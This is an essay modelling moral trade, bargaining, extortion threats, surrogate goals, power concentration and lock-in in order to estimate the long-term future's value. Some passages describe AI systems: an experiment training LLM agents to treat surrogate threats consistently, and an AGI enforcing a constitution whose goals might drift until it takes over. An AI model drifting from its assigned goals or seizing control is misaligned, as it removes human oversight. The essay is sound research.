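In each row, B ends halfway between the 10% it started with and the most that A would concede. For hybrids, that midpoint is 0.1/(2(1 − h)). The formula holds for h between 0.5 and about 0.95. Below that range, both sides do better by dividing the resources, and above it, they use everything for the hybrid.

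Sometimes only one side can make a hybrid. Tomasik imagines a staple with room for a paperclip inside, which the staple maker wouldn't produce unless it got something in return. If such a staple gives A half the value of A's own ideal use, B can bargain its share up from 10% to 15%.

### Less equal bargains and smaller minorities

The 55% and 50% in the table depend on Nash's rule, which divides the available gains evenly even though A is nine times richer. If the division were instead proportional to wealth, A would keep nine-tenths of the range between B's starting point and A's largest concession. B would then get 19% in the different-locations case and 18% with the better hybrid, both far short of a mostly great future.

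B could also do much better than the table suggests. Suppose A is millions of separate owners who compete for B's nearby resources. They value all the nearby resources nine times as much as all the distant ones, so they will bid up to nine percentage points of the distant resources for each point of the nearby ones. At that rate, B can trade its 10% of the nearby resources for the other 90% of the distant ones and end up with all of them. So with the same people and the same holdings, B can end up with anything from 19% to 100%, depending on how they bargain.

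The results also change with the size of the minority. If A puts a share w of its value on nearby resources, Nash bargaining multiplies B's holding by

½ × (1 + 1/(1 − w)),

until B has everything distant. With w = 0.9 this is 5.5, so a group that owns a millionth of all resources ends up with 5.5 millionths. To get more than half the distant galaxies, it would need trading partners who put less than about a millionth of their value on those galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that a group might make such a trade even if it were a much smaller minority than the other. That is plausible if the majority has no use for distant galaxies at all, but a slight taste for them would be enough to prevent it.

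### Why people make so few moral trades

Ord thinks there is strikingly little moral trade today, and his real examples mostly involve votes. In the 2000 and 2004 US presidential elections, websites helped people in different states swap votes. In 2000, for example, a Ralph Nader supporter in a swing state would vote for Al Gore, and in exchange a Gore supporter in a safe state would vote for Nader. In 2012, a site called Repledge planned to pair donations meant for the Democrats with equal donations meant for the Republicans and send both to charity. It closed before making any trades, apparently because of unresolved legal questions.

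Tomasik suggests several reasons why opposing campaigns don't agree to cancel their spending. Each side may overrate its own effectiveness, and some donors may give mainly to show which side they are on. People with sacred values may become less willing to compromise when someone offers them money, though they may accept a concession on another sacred value instead.

Ord's main explanation is a lack of trust. Victoria has to know that Paul isn't secretly eating meat, which Ord calls factual trust. Receipts can help, as can deposits that a cheat would forfeit. She also has to believe that Paul wouldn't have given up meat anyway, and no contract can settle that. A market might even encourage people to start eating meat so that someone will pay them to stop.

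Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligent AI to make contracts unbreakable and bargaining very easy. That would deal with much of the factual problem, but people could still hide what they want. In the case of different locations, suppose A pretends, without being caught, to value nearby and distant resources equally. The formula then gives B only 15%, and A's true score is 0.985 instead of the 0.945 it would get by being honest. B loses most of what trade could have added.

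A successful trade is also only guaranteed to improve the world according to the views of the people who make it. Ord accepts that it could make the world worse according to someone else's view, or according to the correct view if nobody holds it. He thinks this is unlikely because most people's moral views probably cluster near the truth. But on a fussy view, being near the truth may not be enough, and a deal between two mistaken groups could use up resources without adding much value.

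### Why similar views may gain the least

People trade because they value things differently. Moorhouse and MacAskill list some differences that could survive in a very advanced civilisation. Groups may differ in whether they want rocky planets or beautiful nebulae, how patient they are, and how much they dislike the risk that aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. But two linear views that don't discount the future may want the same resources at the same times, and disagree only about what to do with them.

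Moorhouse and MacAskill call this a possible "narcissism of small differences". Annie and Bob both think worship matters most, but they worship different gods and agree that nobody can worship both at once. Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie has more in common with Bob, but she can probably gain more by trading with Claudia. The two utilitarians who wanted different kinds of bliss are like Annie and Bob, because each would want every star for a use the other thinks nearly worthless.

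We can use the earlier model, in which two people's ratings of possible uses are lognormally distributed, to test how often hybrids would help. If their ratings are unrelated, about one use in ten thousand is in the top 1% for both. The table compares a use exactly at the 99th percentile for both people with an even split, in which each person devotes half the resources to a use at their own 99.99th percentile. Each score is a share of what a person would get if all the resources went to their own 99.99th-percentile use.

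| Value at the 84th percentile, compared with the median | Hybrid at the top 1% mark for both | Even split |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 1.6 times | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 2.7 times | 0.25 | 0.51 |

The hybrid is slightly better when most uses are nearly as good as the best, and worse when the tail is fatter. But the model treats uses as random draws. A civilisation that could design bliss and wisdom separately might create a hybrid with nearly the maximum of both, provided the two don't compete for the same resources.

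People with similar values can still do well when their gains from trade are small. If Annie thinks the worship of Bob's god is worth half as much as the worship of her own, Bob's galaxies give her half of what she wants from them without any deal.

Easily satisfied groups can sell their claims to distant resources, but the remaining groups, which hold linear views, may have nothing to offer each other. The correct view's share among those groups then matters a great deal. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that if 1 in N people have altruistic preferences when bargaining takes place, altruists will make up about 10 in N of the people with roughly linear preferences. If one person in a hundred were an altruist, that share would be 10%, the same as B's holding in the examples.

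If all the altruists are linear, the guess assumes that one person in ten has linear preferences of some kind. In its favour, few people today care about resources on a cosmic scale, and those who do are unusually likely to be altruistic. But reflection or great wealth might make linear views more common. A very rich person might want to collect galaxies, for example. If everyone became linear, the altruists' share would fall back to 1%. The altruists would also have to agree with each other. If only a third of them held the correct view, a 10% share for altruists would mean about 3% for that view.

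### Bargaining before or after people grow rich

B's rise to 55% depends on A still wanting something that B has. Suppose the two sides don't bargain until economic growth has given A everything it wanted nearby. A then gets 0.9 in value whatever happens, and it starts with 90% of the distant resources, so its total without a deal is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.99. Only the distant resources are left to bargain over. If a deal gives A a share x of them, A gains 0.1(x − 0.9) and B gains 0.9 − x. These can't both be positive, so B stays at 10%. The delay leaves B 45 percentage points worse off, even though neither side's tastes have changed.

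The same could happen to humanity as a whole. Many people today would probably give up a claim to a distant galaxy in return for health and security. Once they are very rich, their remaining wants may never level off, and they will have little reason to sell that claim.

An early deal can also act as insurance. Tomasik gives the example of an egoist who wants one immortal copy of herself. She has almost no chance of winning control of the universe, but a compromise could satisfy her completely while taking very little from everyone else. Someone who thinks a happy brain's value grows with the square of its size would refuse such insurance, because half of all matter would give her only a quarter of the possible value, while an even chance of getting all of it has an expected value of half. Tomasik thinks views like this are rare.

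People also don't yet know what they would value after long reflection. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that this uncertainty might make them more willing to accept a widely endorsed way of reflecting and live with the results. People who already knew the results and disliked them would be harder to persuade. But an early bargain helps the correct moral view only if someone bargains on its behalf. If today's altruists are wrong about what is good, they need to acquire claims to resources without committing to a particular use for them.

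Distance is another reason to settle terms early. Tomasik calculates that representatives from the edge of our supercluster of galaxies would need 55 million years to reach a meeting at its centre, even if they were sent as signals at the speed of light, and their decisions would take as long to get back. He therefore thinks the easiest time to divide the universe is before the first self-copying probes leave. Each group could take its own region, or every probe could carry the same agreed mixture of projects, so that no group would gain by grabbing extra territory. Either plan requires digital minds to keep to the agreement for billions of years, which Tomasik doubts anyone could guarantee.

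### Goods that everyone wants a little

So far each side has had its own goals, but people with different priorities may also share a weak moral preference. If enough of them act on it together, that preference could outweigh everything else they want. In *Moral public goods*, Christiano (2020) explains this with a kingdom of a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble is 10,000 times as rich as a peasant and cares as much about himself as about all the peasants together.

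In a society with 1,000 nobles, a dollar might do 10,000 times as much good for a peasant as for a noble, while each noble cares about any one peasant only a millionth as much as he cares about himself. He then values a dollar given to a peasant at a hundredth of a dollar he keeps, so he doesn't give. But a tax of one dollar on every noble sends $1,000 to the peasants, which he values at ten times the dollar he loses. Every noble would therefore vote for the tax, although none would give voluntarily. Christiano calls such redistribution a moral public good, because many people want it for moral reasons but nobody wants it enough to fund it alone.

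Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) applies the idea to the distant future. In its example, a million people each own a galaxy and can fill it with simulated copies of themselves or with flourishing civilisations that everybody values. Each person values a galaxy of her own copies a thousand times as much as a galaxy of civilisations, and places almost no value on other people's copies. Without an agreement, they all make copies of themselves. If they all agree to make civilisations instead, each gets a million galaxies of civilisations, which together are worth a thousand times as much to her as one galaxy of her own copies.

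Moral public goods can produce much larger gains than hybrid goods. When two linear parties hold equal shares, even a perfect hybrid only doubles what each of them gets. In the earlier example, B could gain more than that because it started with only 10%, but A started with 90% and could gain only a ninth. For a hundred equal parties to each gain a hundredfold from a hybrid, it would have to be nearly ideal on a hundred different views, whereas a moral public good only has to be something that everyone values a little.

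A second example allows for ordinary comforts too. Ten billion people share $100 trillion, and each person's satisfaction is

√x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g,

where x is what she spends on basic goods for herself, y what she spends on simulated copies and g what everyone together spends on the shared good.

| Who decides | Basic goods | Simulated copies | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person who owns everything | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
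| Ten billion people, separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people, together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Another dollar spent on copies adds 0.025. If everyone instead gives a dollar to the shared good, each person gains 10 billion × 5 × 10⁻¹², or 0.05, so they all prefer to give. Each person's satisfaction rises from 260 to 505. With only four billion people, each would gain 0.02, so they would spend nothing on the shared good even if they could coordinate perfectly. In this example, coordination makes no difference unless at least five billion people share power. Forethought considers it quite plausible that people will value their private goals a few thousand or a few million times as much as shared ones, and somewhat plausible that the ratio will reach a few billion.

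The agreement is fragile because anyone who breaks it gains. If one person keeps her money while everyone else pays, her satisfaction rises to about 755, and the shared good shrinks by too little for her to notice. Better contracts may not solve this. People might even redesign themselves to stop caring about the shared good, so that nobody could expect them to pay. Social pressure works best in communities of a few hundred or a few thousand people, and taxation has the best record on a large scale.

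Forethought also discusses evidential cooperation in large worlds, a kind of acausal cooperation. Someone who thinks that many distant beings reason as she does may take her own choice as evidence of theirs. If she contributes to the shared good, they probably do too, so she has no reason to free-ride. Even a dictator might contribute on these grounds. This reasoning works only for people who accept that way of making decisions and believe that enough such beings exist.

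The results also depend on people's wants for copies and for the shared good never levelling off. Forethought notes that people's behaviour today also fits a pattern in which they spend a fixed share of their money on each kind of good, whatever its price. The earlier comparison of billionaires' giving fitted the same pattern. If this pattern continues, coordination would make the shared good far cheaper for each person without increasing the share they spend on it. With some other preferences, distributing wealth more widely can even reduce spending on shared goods.

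Earlier, an estimator assumed that people who discovered the moral truth might have only a 30% chance of acting on it, because they would care more about other things. Where the argument works, caring slightly may be enough, given enough people and good coordination, but they still have to share the right goal. On a linear view, if altruists own 1% of resources and everyone else's resources achieve a thousandth of what they could, the future reaches about 1% of its possible value. If everyone else switched to a shared good 30% as valuable as the best use, the total would be about 31%, but if that good was worthless, the total would stay at about 1%.

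### Voting, equal shares and bargaining

Tomasik points out that bargains favour the powerful, even though many people think everyone deserves an equal say over the future. Suppose B's supporters are 10% of the population but own only 1% of the resources. In the different-locations case, Nash bargaining would raise their share to 5.5%. If society first divided resources equally among everyone, they would start with 10% and end with 55%.

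Majority voting could leave B's supporters with nothing. If A's supporters are the majority and vote together, they can take both the nearby and the distant resources. The disagreement point is then 1 for A and 0 for B, and B's supporters have nothing to trade. The majority could also ban what B's supporters value most, even if the ban did A little good. Real majorities are usually less united, and Ord notes that a small party with the deciding votes can support several government bills in return for the one policy it cares about most.

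Voting has an advantage over bargaining when people can't coordinate to fund a shared good. Ten billion people with equal shares would spend nothing on it, but they would all vote for a tax to fund it. Forethought tentatively favours spreading power widely under a government that can tax people for the shared goods they vote for. Such taxes can leave minorities worse off. If the tax took half of everyone's resources for something B considers worthless, B's holdings would fall from 10% to 5% of the original total, though B would still have 10% of what remained. In the case of different locations, B would end up with 55% of the remaining distant resources, which is 27.5% of the original total and half of what it would get without the tax.

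Moorhouse and MacAskill also distinguish procedures that give people what they want from procedures that pool their judgments about what is right. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering a moral question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority will be wrong just as often. But people who grow up in the same culture are likely to make the same mistakes, so their votes contain less information than the same number of independent votes. Bargaining lets a minority keep its share of resources, which is safer when most people are wrong, because a minority that is right can use its share well, but it also lets a mistaken minority waste its share when most people are right.

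## Checking for threats, concentrated power and early lock-in

The bargains between A and B assumed that if talks failed, each side would use what it already owned. But a side that can hurt the other can threaten to do so, and the two may then end up with a worse world than if they had never met. Forethought's Moorhouse and MacAskill count threats among the blockers, which are events or arrangements that prevent a mostly-great future even if many people want one. Power can also become concentrated among a few people, people can make permanent decisions too early, and majorities can forbid what a minority values most. Estimates of convergence and trade usually assume good conditions, so anyone making one has to allow separately for the chance that those conditions never arrive.

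### Why the victim of a threat loses either way

Each side in a trade offers something the other wants, and either can walk away no worse off. An extortionist offers only to refrain from a harm they would otherwise have no reason to cause. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine Bob, who cares a great deal about animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice can commit to mistreating large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will use for things he considers worthless.

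Suppose Alice owns 90% of all resources and Bob 10%, and both have linear views. Alice threatens to spend 1% of all resources on cruelty, which in Bob's view would do as much harm as spending 20% on his ideal use would do good. If Bob gives Alice t percentage points to prevent this, he is 20 − t better off than if she carries out the threat. She is 1 + t better off, because she also keeps the 1% she would have spent on cruelty. Under Nash's rule, they choose the t that maximizes the product of these gains, which is 9.5.

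| What happens | Alice's score | Bob's score |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can make threats | 90 | 10 |
| Bob pays | 99.5 | 0.5 |
| Bob refuses and Alice carries out the threat | 89 | −10 |

Bob loses nearly everything even if nobody harms any animals. *Factors of extortion scenarios* observes that the payoffs have the same structure as those in bargaining over gains from trade, since both sides prefer a payment to the harm. But Bob gains only in comparison with a harm that Alice devised to make him pay.

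Trade and extortion can be hard to tell apart. Someone who would eat meat anyway and accepts money to stop is trading, while someone who starts eating meat in order to be paid is extorting, and the person paying may not know which it is. Alice could also threaten to destroy something Bob values, or to withhold a good she could easily provide. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry less about these cases, because causing a specific harm usually gives her more leverage for the same resources.

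If Alice and Bob could predict each other perfectly, Alice would never make a threat that Bob was going to refuse. Threats get carried out when one side misjudges the other, or when either is thinking about later encounters. Alice may want future victims to believe her, and Bob may want to deter other extortionists. The unbreakable contracts that would help moral trade could also make threats more believable. People who hold the correct moral view may be less willing than others to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion without using threats to recover any.

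### How much value executed threats remove

An executed threat is harm that someone actually carries out because the other side refused a demand. Let e be the share of all resources that goes to executed threats, and let a unit of bads weigh w times as much as a unit of goods. If people put everything else to its best use, the future is worth

1 − e − we.

If 1% of resources go to carrying out threats and bads weigh 20 times as much as goods, the harm removes 0.2 of the best feasible value. Those resources could also have added 0.01, so the total loss is 0.21.

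| Weight of bads compared with goods | Loss if 1% of resources go to executed threats | Share of resources that removes half the value | Share that removes all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 25% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.11 | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| 20 | 0.21 | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 1.01 | 0.5% | 1% |

The first and last rows use MacAskill and Moorhouse's own examples, which assume that threateners use each unit of resources in the worst possible way. Bads might weigh more than goods because suffering matters more than happiness, or because the worst things take fewer resources to make than anything good enough to compensate for them. In draft work that allows for uncertainty between moral views, MacAskill arrives at a weight of roughly 4 to 10 for bads such as suffering. If 1% of resources went to executed threats, the loss would then be between 0.05 and 0.11.

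These losses matter more when the future barely qualifies as mostly great. When A and B wanted resources in different places, trade raised B's share of the best feasible value from 10% to 55%. If A then spent 1% of all resources on executed threats against B, at a weight of 20, that share would fall to 35%.

Someone estimating the value of the future can check whether she has left out threats by looking for futures worth less than zero in her estimate. If every bargain she has imagined leaves altruists with at least what they started with, she has counted the gains from bargaining but not the threats.

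### Results for different moral views

Forethought's essay considers how likely trade is to produce a mostly-great future on different moral views. It first assumes that threats that are carried out use a small but meaningful fraction of resources, and then assumes that people can prevent such threats. In the table, a ceiling means a low limit on the value humanity can add.

| Correct moral view | Chance of a mostly-great future with some executed threats | Chance without them |
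|---|---|---|
| Ceiling, bads netted against goods, similar weights | Likely | Likely |
| Ceiling, bads netted against goods, bads weigh much more | Unlikely | Likely |
| Ceiling, counted separately, badness has a comparable floor | Unlikely, and worth zero at most | Likely |
| Ceiling, counted separately, badness has no floor or a far lower one | Unlikely, and probably worse than extinction | Likely |
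| Linear, similar weights | Unlikely unless other views want compatible things | Unlikely unless other views want compatible things |
| Linear, bads weigh much more | Unlikely | Unlikely |

Threats change the answer in the middle three rows. With netting, the change can be abrupt. Suppose 10% of resources produce what the view counts as good, and 1% go to carrying out threats. If bads weigh 9 times as much as goods, the balance is positive and the future scores almost 1. If they weigh 11 times as much, it scores almost −1.

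The optimism about separate counting is hard to reconcile with Moorhouse and MacAskill's earlier calculation. In that calculation, a civilisation settled around every reachable star lost half its value if one part in 10²² of what it produced was bad. Preventing threats would not be enough, because neglect, accidents and ordinary selfishness also cause suffering. People with this view could get most of the good they want from a few star systems, and could trade away all their other claims in return for promises not to create anything bad. But almost everyone would have to make those promises and keep them.

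The table also depends on how common executed threats will be, which nobody knows. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't estimate this, and say they have not looked into the problem in any depth. They describe the public literature as very limited, partly because learning about threats can sometimes make people more likely to use them, so researchers are reluctant to publish. Anyone estimating e therefore has little evidence to use and should try several values.

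### Redirecting threats or outlawing them

The best-developed proposal is to make threats harmless when people do make them. Someone adopts a surrogate goal, an extra aim, so that threats will target it instead of what they really care about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld suggested the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann first wrote about it publicly a year later. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* gives the example of an agent who wants above all to survive. She changes her values so that she also hates the idea of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. An extortionist can then threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her, and if she refuses to pay, carrying out the threat kills nobody.

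Humans can't easily change their values like this, so Baumann has advanced AI systems in mind. Even if the method works perfectly, the victim still gives in as often as before. The method would remove the −10 in the example of Alice and Bob but leave Bob with 0.5.

The surrogate also has to be about as tempting a target as the original goal. Extortionists will ignore a less tempting surrogate or punish people for adopting it, while a more tempting one invites extra extortion. A person may not know how tempting her surrogate is, because the extortionist knows better than she does what it would take to carry out each threat. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann suggests making the surrogate somewhat more tempting to be safe, though this weakens her bargaining position. *Surrogate goals under uncertainty* (2019) models a different problem, in which both sides are unsure about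 each other but each knows how unsure the other is.

Surrogate goals are also hard to make credible, because we usually learn what people care about from what they do, and a good surrogate goal shouldn't affect what its owner does in ordinary life. Relatives who all want the same person to live need to coordinate their surrogates too. If each adopts a different one, an extortionist may go back to threatening that person's life, because that puts pressure on the whole family at once.

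Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, ran what they believe are the first experiments on the idea. They wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens a language model's user, for example by saying they will spend $100 on advertisements attacking the user's business. In a matching version, the person threatens to burn $100 instead. The researchers wanted the model to give in equally often in both versions. Simply instructing it to do so worked poorly. Further training worked best, closely followed by a three-step method in which the model detects a threat to burn money, rewrites it as the ordinary threat, and answers the rewritten version without seeing the original.

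The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 other scenarios where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by about 1% to 5%, compared with more than 10% for a simple instruction that didn't ask the model to reason first. The experiment used old models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and let them only give in or refuse. The researchers expect more trouble when a target can respond in many ways or a threat affects a third party. The experiment tested only how targets respond, so it provides no evidence that extortionists would switch to burning money.

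A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents act that leaves every party at least as well off as by default. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) study players who act through computer programs that can read each other's code. They prove that under mild conditions on the players' beliefs, every player prefers a program that can renegotiate a bad outcome. But the proof depends on the programs being open to inspection, and rival groups may not want to let others inspect theirs.

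Enforceable law could go further by protecting Bob's resources as well as the animals. Most legal systems already punish blackmail and threats of violence, and many void contracts signed under duress. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that the law still permits plenty of pressure. For example, a man may ask a woman for money and truthfully tell her that he will be miserable without it, even if this distresses her. They take this as a sign that value-destroying threats are hard to define objectively. They also doubt that everyone would accept and obey such a law. In the example of Alice and Bob, Alice expects 99.5 with threats and 90 without, so she has no reason to agree to a ban unless someone can threaten her too.

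### Power in few hands

Trade can help the correct moral view only if someone with power holds it. If each of n people with power has the same chance p of holding it, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The table uses p = 1% and gives everyone an equal share of the world's resources.

| People with power | Chance that at least one holds the correct view | Share that each person owns |
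|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 0.1% |

If only one person in a million held the correct view, it would take about 700,000 people with power to make the chance even.

In every row, people with the correct view own 1% of resources on average. If nobody trades and all other uses of resources are worthless, concentrating power therefore leaves the expected value of the future unchanged, at 1% of the maximum. A single ruler has a 1% chance of achieving the maximum, while a thousand owners almost certainly achieve about 1% of it.

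Trade makes spreading power worthwhile. In the different-locations case, where A put 90% of its value on nearby resources, Nash bargaining multiplied a small holding by 5.5. If the owners with the correct view bargain together, a world of a thousand owners is worth about 5.5% on average. A single ruler has nobody to trade with, so the average under one ruler stays at 1%. If the other owners put only 1% of their value on distant galaxies, the multiplier is about 50, and a holding of 1% is just enough for a mostly-great future.

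Independence is a strong assumption, because people who gain power together often share a country, a company or an education. If the thousand owners belonged to ten groups whose members all thought alike, the chance that anyone held the correct view would be under 10%. The result also depends on how likely each person is to reach the correct view. If that chance were 90%, even a lone dictator would probably reach it.

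But MacAskill expects people who seize power over the whole world to be unusually likely to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. They would also never have to answer a moral argument they disliked. A sole ruler would end threats between rivals but might torture enemies for entertainment, so the value of the future could still fall below zero.

If someone's estimate of the gains from trade would be the same whether ten people or ten billion held power, they have not accounted for concentrated power.

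### Decisions that outlast the people who made them

Convergence and trade both take time, and people may settle the direction of the future before either has much effect. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill uses a definition of lock-in from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of the future becomes locked in at some moment if people could not predict its long-run form before then but could predict it much better afterwards. Change may still be possible, as when a ruler could reform her regime but never will.

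No regime has lasted forever, because rulers die, children reject their parents' values, and inventions and invasions upset the established order. MacAskill argues that AI could remove all of these causes of change. He thinks it reasonably likely that people alive today will see artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any intellectual work a human can, and that AGI would then compress a lot of technological progress into years or decades.

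MacAskill's central mechanism is an institution run by an AGI. A dominant country trains an AGI with the goal of enforcing a particular constitution and gives it control over military and police robots. It stores copies of the AGI in many places so that no accident can destroy them all, and periodically reloads the original to check whether later versions' goals have drifted. MacAskill compares reloading the original to settling constitutional disputes by conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton. Rival countries could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way if each could verify the goals of the other's AI systems.

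Other technologies would remove the usual causes of change. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind, he could have staffed the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A regime that designs its citizens can make people who will never want to rebel, so it has no need for secret police. Even without a dictator, people who choose the values of the next generation might pass on the moral opinions of their own time. Zealots could edit their own minds so that no evidence would weaken their faith. Once people have invented nearly everything they can, new technology will no longer disrupt anyone's plans.

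Settling space could have a similar effect without anyone intending it. MacAskill thinks star systems are probably much easier to defend than to attack, since an invader would have to cross light years in plain view and might hit a cloud of dust while travelling at close to the speed of light. If so, the first owners could keep what they had claimed for as long as they liked.

A regime also doesn't need all these technologies from the start. Leaders who are secure for ten years can use that time to become secure for another twenty, and then for another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each period is twice as long as the last and the regime has a 90% chance of surviving each one, it will almost certainly fall eventually, but it has about a 35% chance of lasting ten thousand years and a 4% chance of lasting ten billion. With a 99% chance of surviving each period, its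 chance of lasting ten billion years is 74%.

Sceptics reply that the effects of anything people do now will eventually fade, as the effects of past actions nearly always have. MacAskill answers by comparing history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. The comparison illustrates how a long period of instability can end, but it gives no reason to think this one will end soon.

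There are more specific doubts about each mechanism. An AGI can preserve a constitution only if its makers can give it that exact goal and detect any drift. If they can't, the AGI may take over instead, which in most cases would count against Surviving. Defenders' advantage in space might not last, since castles and trenches favoured defenders only until attackers found ways to overcome them. MacAskill concedes that even if nobody could conquer a star system, ideas could still spread between systems and change what their owners wanted. A dictator might also reflect at length or give up power.

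MacAskill says he is not confident that any of these events will happen. He estimates that this century will remove about a third of the variance in the future's value, with extinction and AI takeover accounting for less than half of that. A sixth or more of the variance would then be settled by other means, which is a lot for one century, but most of the uncertainty would remain in 2100.

To check for early lock-in, an estimator can estimate when each step she relies on would happen. For example, patient altruists who start with 1% of all wealth would need about 460 years to own half of it if their wealth grew one percentage point a year faster than everyone else's. If she expects people to claim the stars within a century, she can't count on the altruists reaching that share in time. Lock-in could also preserve good arrangements, such as open debate and fair bargaining, so she has to ask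 what is likely to be in place when it happens.

### What a majority can forbid

Even if altruists owned a tenth of all resources and kept them safe from extortion, a majority could still ban the uses altruists value most, much as most rich countries prohibit MDMA and psychedelic drugs. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that these drugs are arguably not very harmful to society and that a minority values them highly.

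Suppose 70 of 100 voters would each gain one unit from a ban and the other 30 would each lose 100. The ban passes, though total losses are 3,000 units and total gains only 70. If payments were allowed, the minority would be better off paying each of the 70 voters more than one unit to drop the ban. But the majority might then extort the minority by proposing bans just to collect the payments. The vote also may not reflect what people want, since some will vote mainly to show loyalty to their group.

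The best use of resources may be especially vulnerable to being blocked. If the correct moral view is as strange as Moorhouse and MacAskill expect, the projects it recommends could look pointless or repellent to most voters. Anyone who multiplies the altruists' resources by the value they could create is assuming that nobody will stop them.

A constitution could protect minorities by letting owners do as they please with their own galaxies. But the same right would protect someone who filled a galaxy with suffering, out of indifference or to carry out a threat. Any authority strong enough to prevent that could also forbid what altruists want to build, so the outcome depends on whether people can agree on a rule that prohibits cruelty but still allows things that merely seem strange.

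## Combining the parts into an estimate

An estimator can calculate Flourishing by multiplying the probability of each kind of future described so far by its value, then adding the results. It is harder to decide what a future is worth when moral views differ, and to know how far to trust the estimate.

### What people have estimated

In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it could be. Some arguments in Forethought's essay on convergence and compromise moved him closer to 10%, and further analysis lowered his estimate slightly, to between 5% and 10%. He doesn't say how much each argument contributed. He and Moorhouse find broad convergence unlikely and see more promise in partial convergence followed by trade, but they warn that threats could remove most of the value from futures where people bargain.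 They think these considerations count against extreme views on which Flourishing is close to zero.

It takes a lot of confidence to estimate that the future will, on average, be worth less than 1% of the best possible one. A mostly-great future is worth more than half as much as the best, so if no future is worse than extinction, the chance of a mostly-great one must be below 2%. MacAskill could therefore raise his estimate without becoming convinced that trade would work. Someone who starts near zero and then gives a 15% chance to futures half as good as the best ends up at about 7.5%. By the same reasoning, an estimate of 10% allows at most a 20% chance of a mostly-great future, unless futures worse than extinction pull the average down.

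Tomasik's estimate in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011, last updated 2019) sounds much gloomier. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that if humans or their descendants colonise space, they will cause more suffering than they prevent. He counts only suffering, not happiness or anything else of value, and excludes whatever people worried about suffering might gain through compromise.

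Somebody could accept both Tomasik's figure and MacAskill's. A settled universe with a trillion happy lives for every miserable one would probably fall within Tomasik's 70%, but its value might be close to 1 on a linear view that weighs happiness and suffering equally. Tomasik's figure also covers only whether suffering rises or falls, not by how much. If colonisation prevented three times as much suffering in the good cases as it caused in the bad ones, it would reduce suffering on average, since 0.3 × 3 is more than 0.7 × 1.

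Christiano guesses that a future shaped by humanity's mixture of values would be perhaps a tenth as good as one shaped by his own. This looks more like MacAskill's estimate, but it assumes that bargaining succeeds. If bargaining failed half the time and the future was then worth nothing, the future would on average be only 5% as good as one shaped by Christiano's values.

### An illustration for a linear view

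The next table combines the main possibilities for someone with a linear view. The probabilities are conditional on survival, and all the numbers are invented to show how the calculation works.

| Scenario | Probability | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something blocks a good future | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Broad convergence | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Partial convergence, with trade | 0.3 | 0.125 | 0.0375 |
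| Nobody aims at the good | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.0002 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.118 |

Broad convergence scores 0.8 because people who agree on the goal may still waste some resources. The 0.125 is the value a minority with a tenth of all resources got by making a hybrid good worth 60% of each side's ideal. The 0.001 allows for people producing a little of what matters while pursuing their own interests.

Flourishing comes to about 12%. If every future in a scenario has exactly the value shown, 10% of futures are mostly great. Broad convergence provides more than two-thirds of the 12%, although it happens only one time in ten. Even making the last scenario ten times as valuable would add less than a fifth of a percentage point.

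Here is what happens when she changes some of the inputs.

| Change | Flourishing | Futures that are mostly great |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 10% |
| Trade is worth 0.55 | 25% | 40% |
| Threats take 0.2 from the original trade value | 6% | 10% |
| Trade is worth 0.55 and threats take 0.2 from it | 19% | 10% |
| Broad convergence falls to 0.05 and partial convergence rises to 0.35 | 8% | 5% |
| Blocking falls to 0.2 and the other scenarios grow in proportion | 16% | 13% |

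The value of 0.55 comes from the bargain in which the majority cared mostly about nearby resources and the minority bought distant ones. Using this value doubles the average but quadruples the share of mostly-great futures, because the whole scenario crosses the threshold for counting as mostly great. At 0.49, the average would still be 23%, but the share would stay at 10%.

The deduction of 0.2 is roughly the loss on a linear view if 1% of resources go to carrying out threats and bads weigh 20 times as much as goods. In the third row, it lowers the average value of the trading scenario to −0.075, which is worse than extinction, although the overall estimate stays positive.

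An estimator who doesn't know which bargain people will reach should average the values she thinks possible. If 0.125 and 0.55 are equally likely, trade is worth about 0.34, and Flourishing is about 18%. The same method applies when the possibilities differ by orders of magnitude. If 0.001 and 0.55 are equally likely, the expected value is about 0.28. People are tempted to use the midpoint on a logarithmic scale instead, which is about 0.02, but this in effect ignores the possibility that trade works well.

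### Futures worse than extinction

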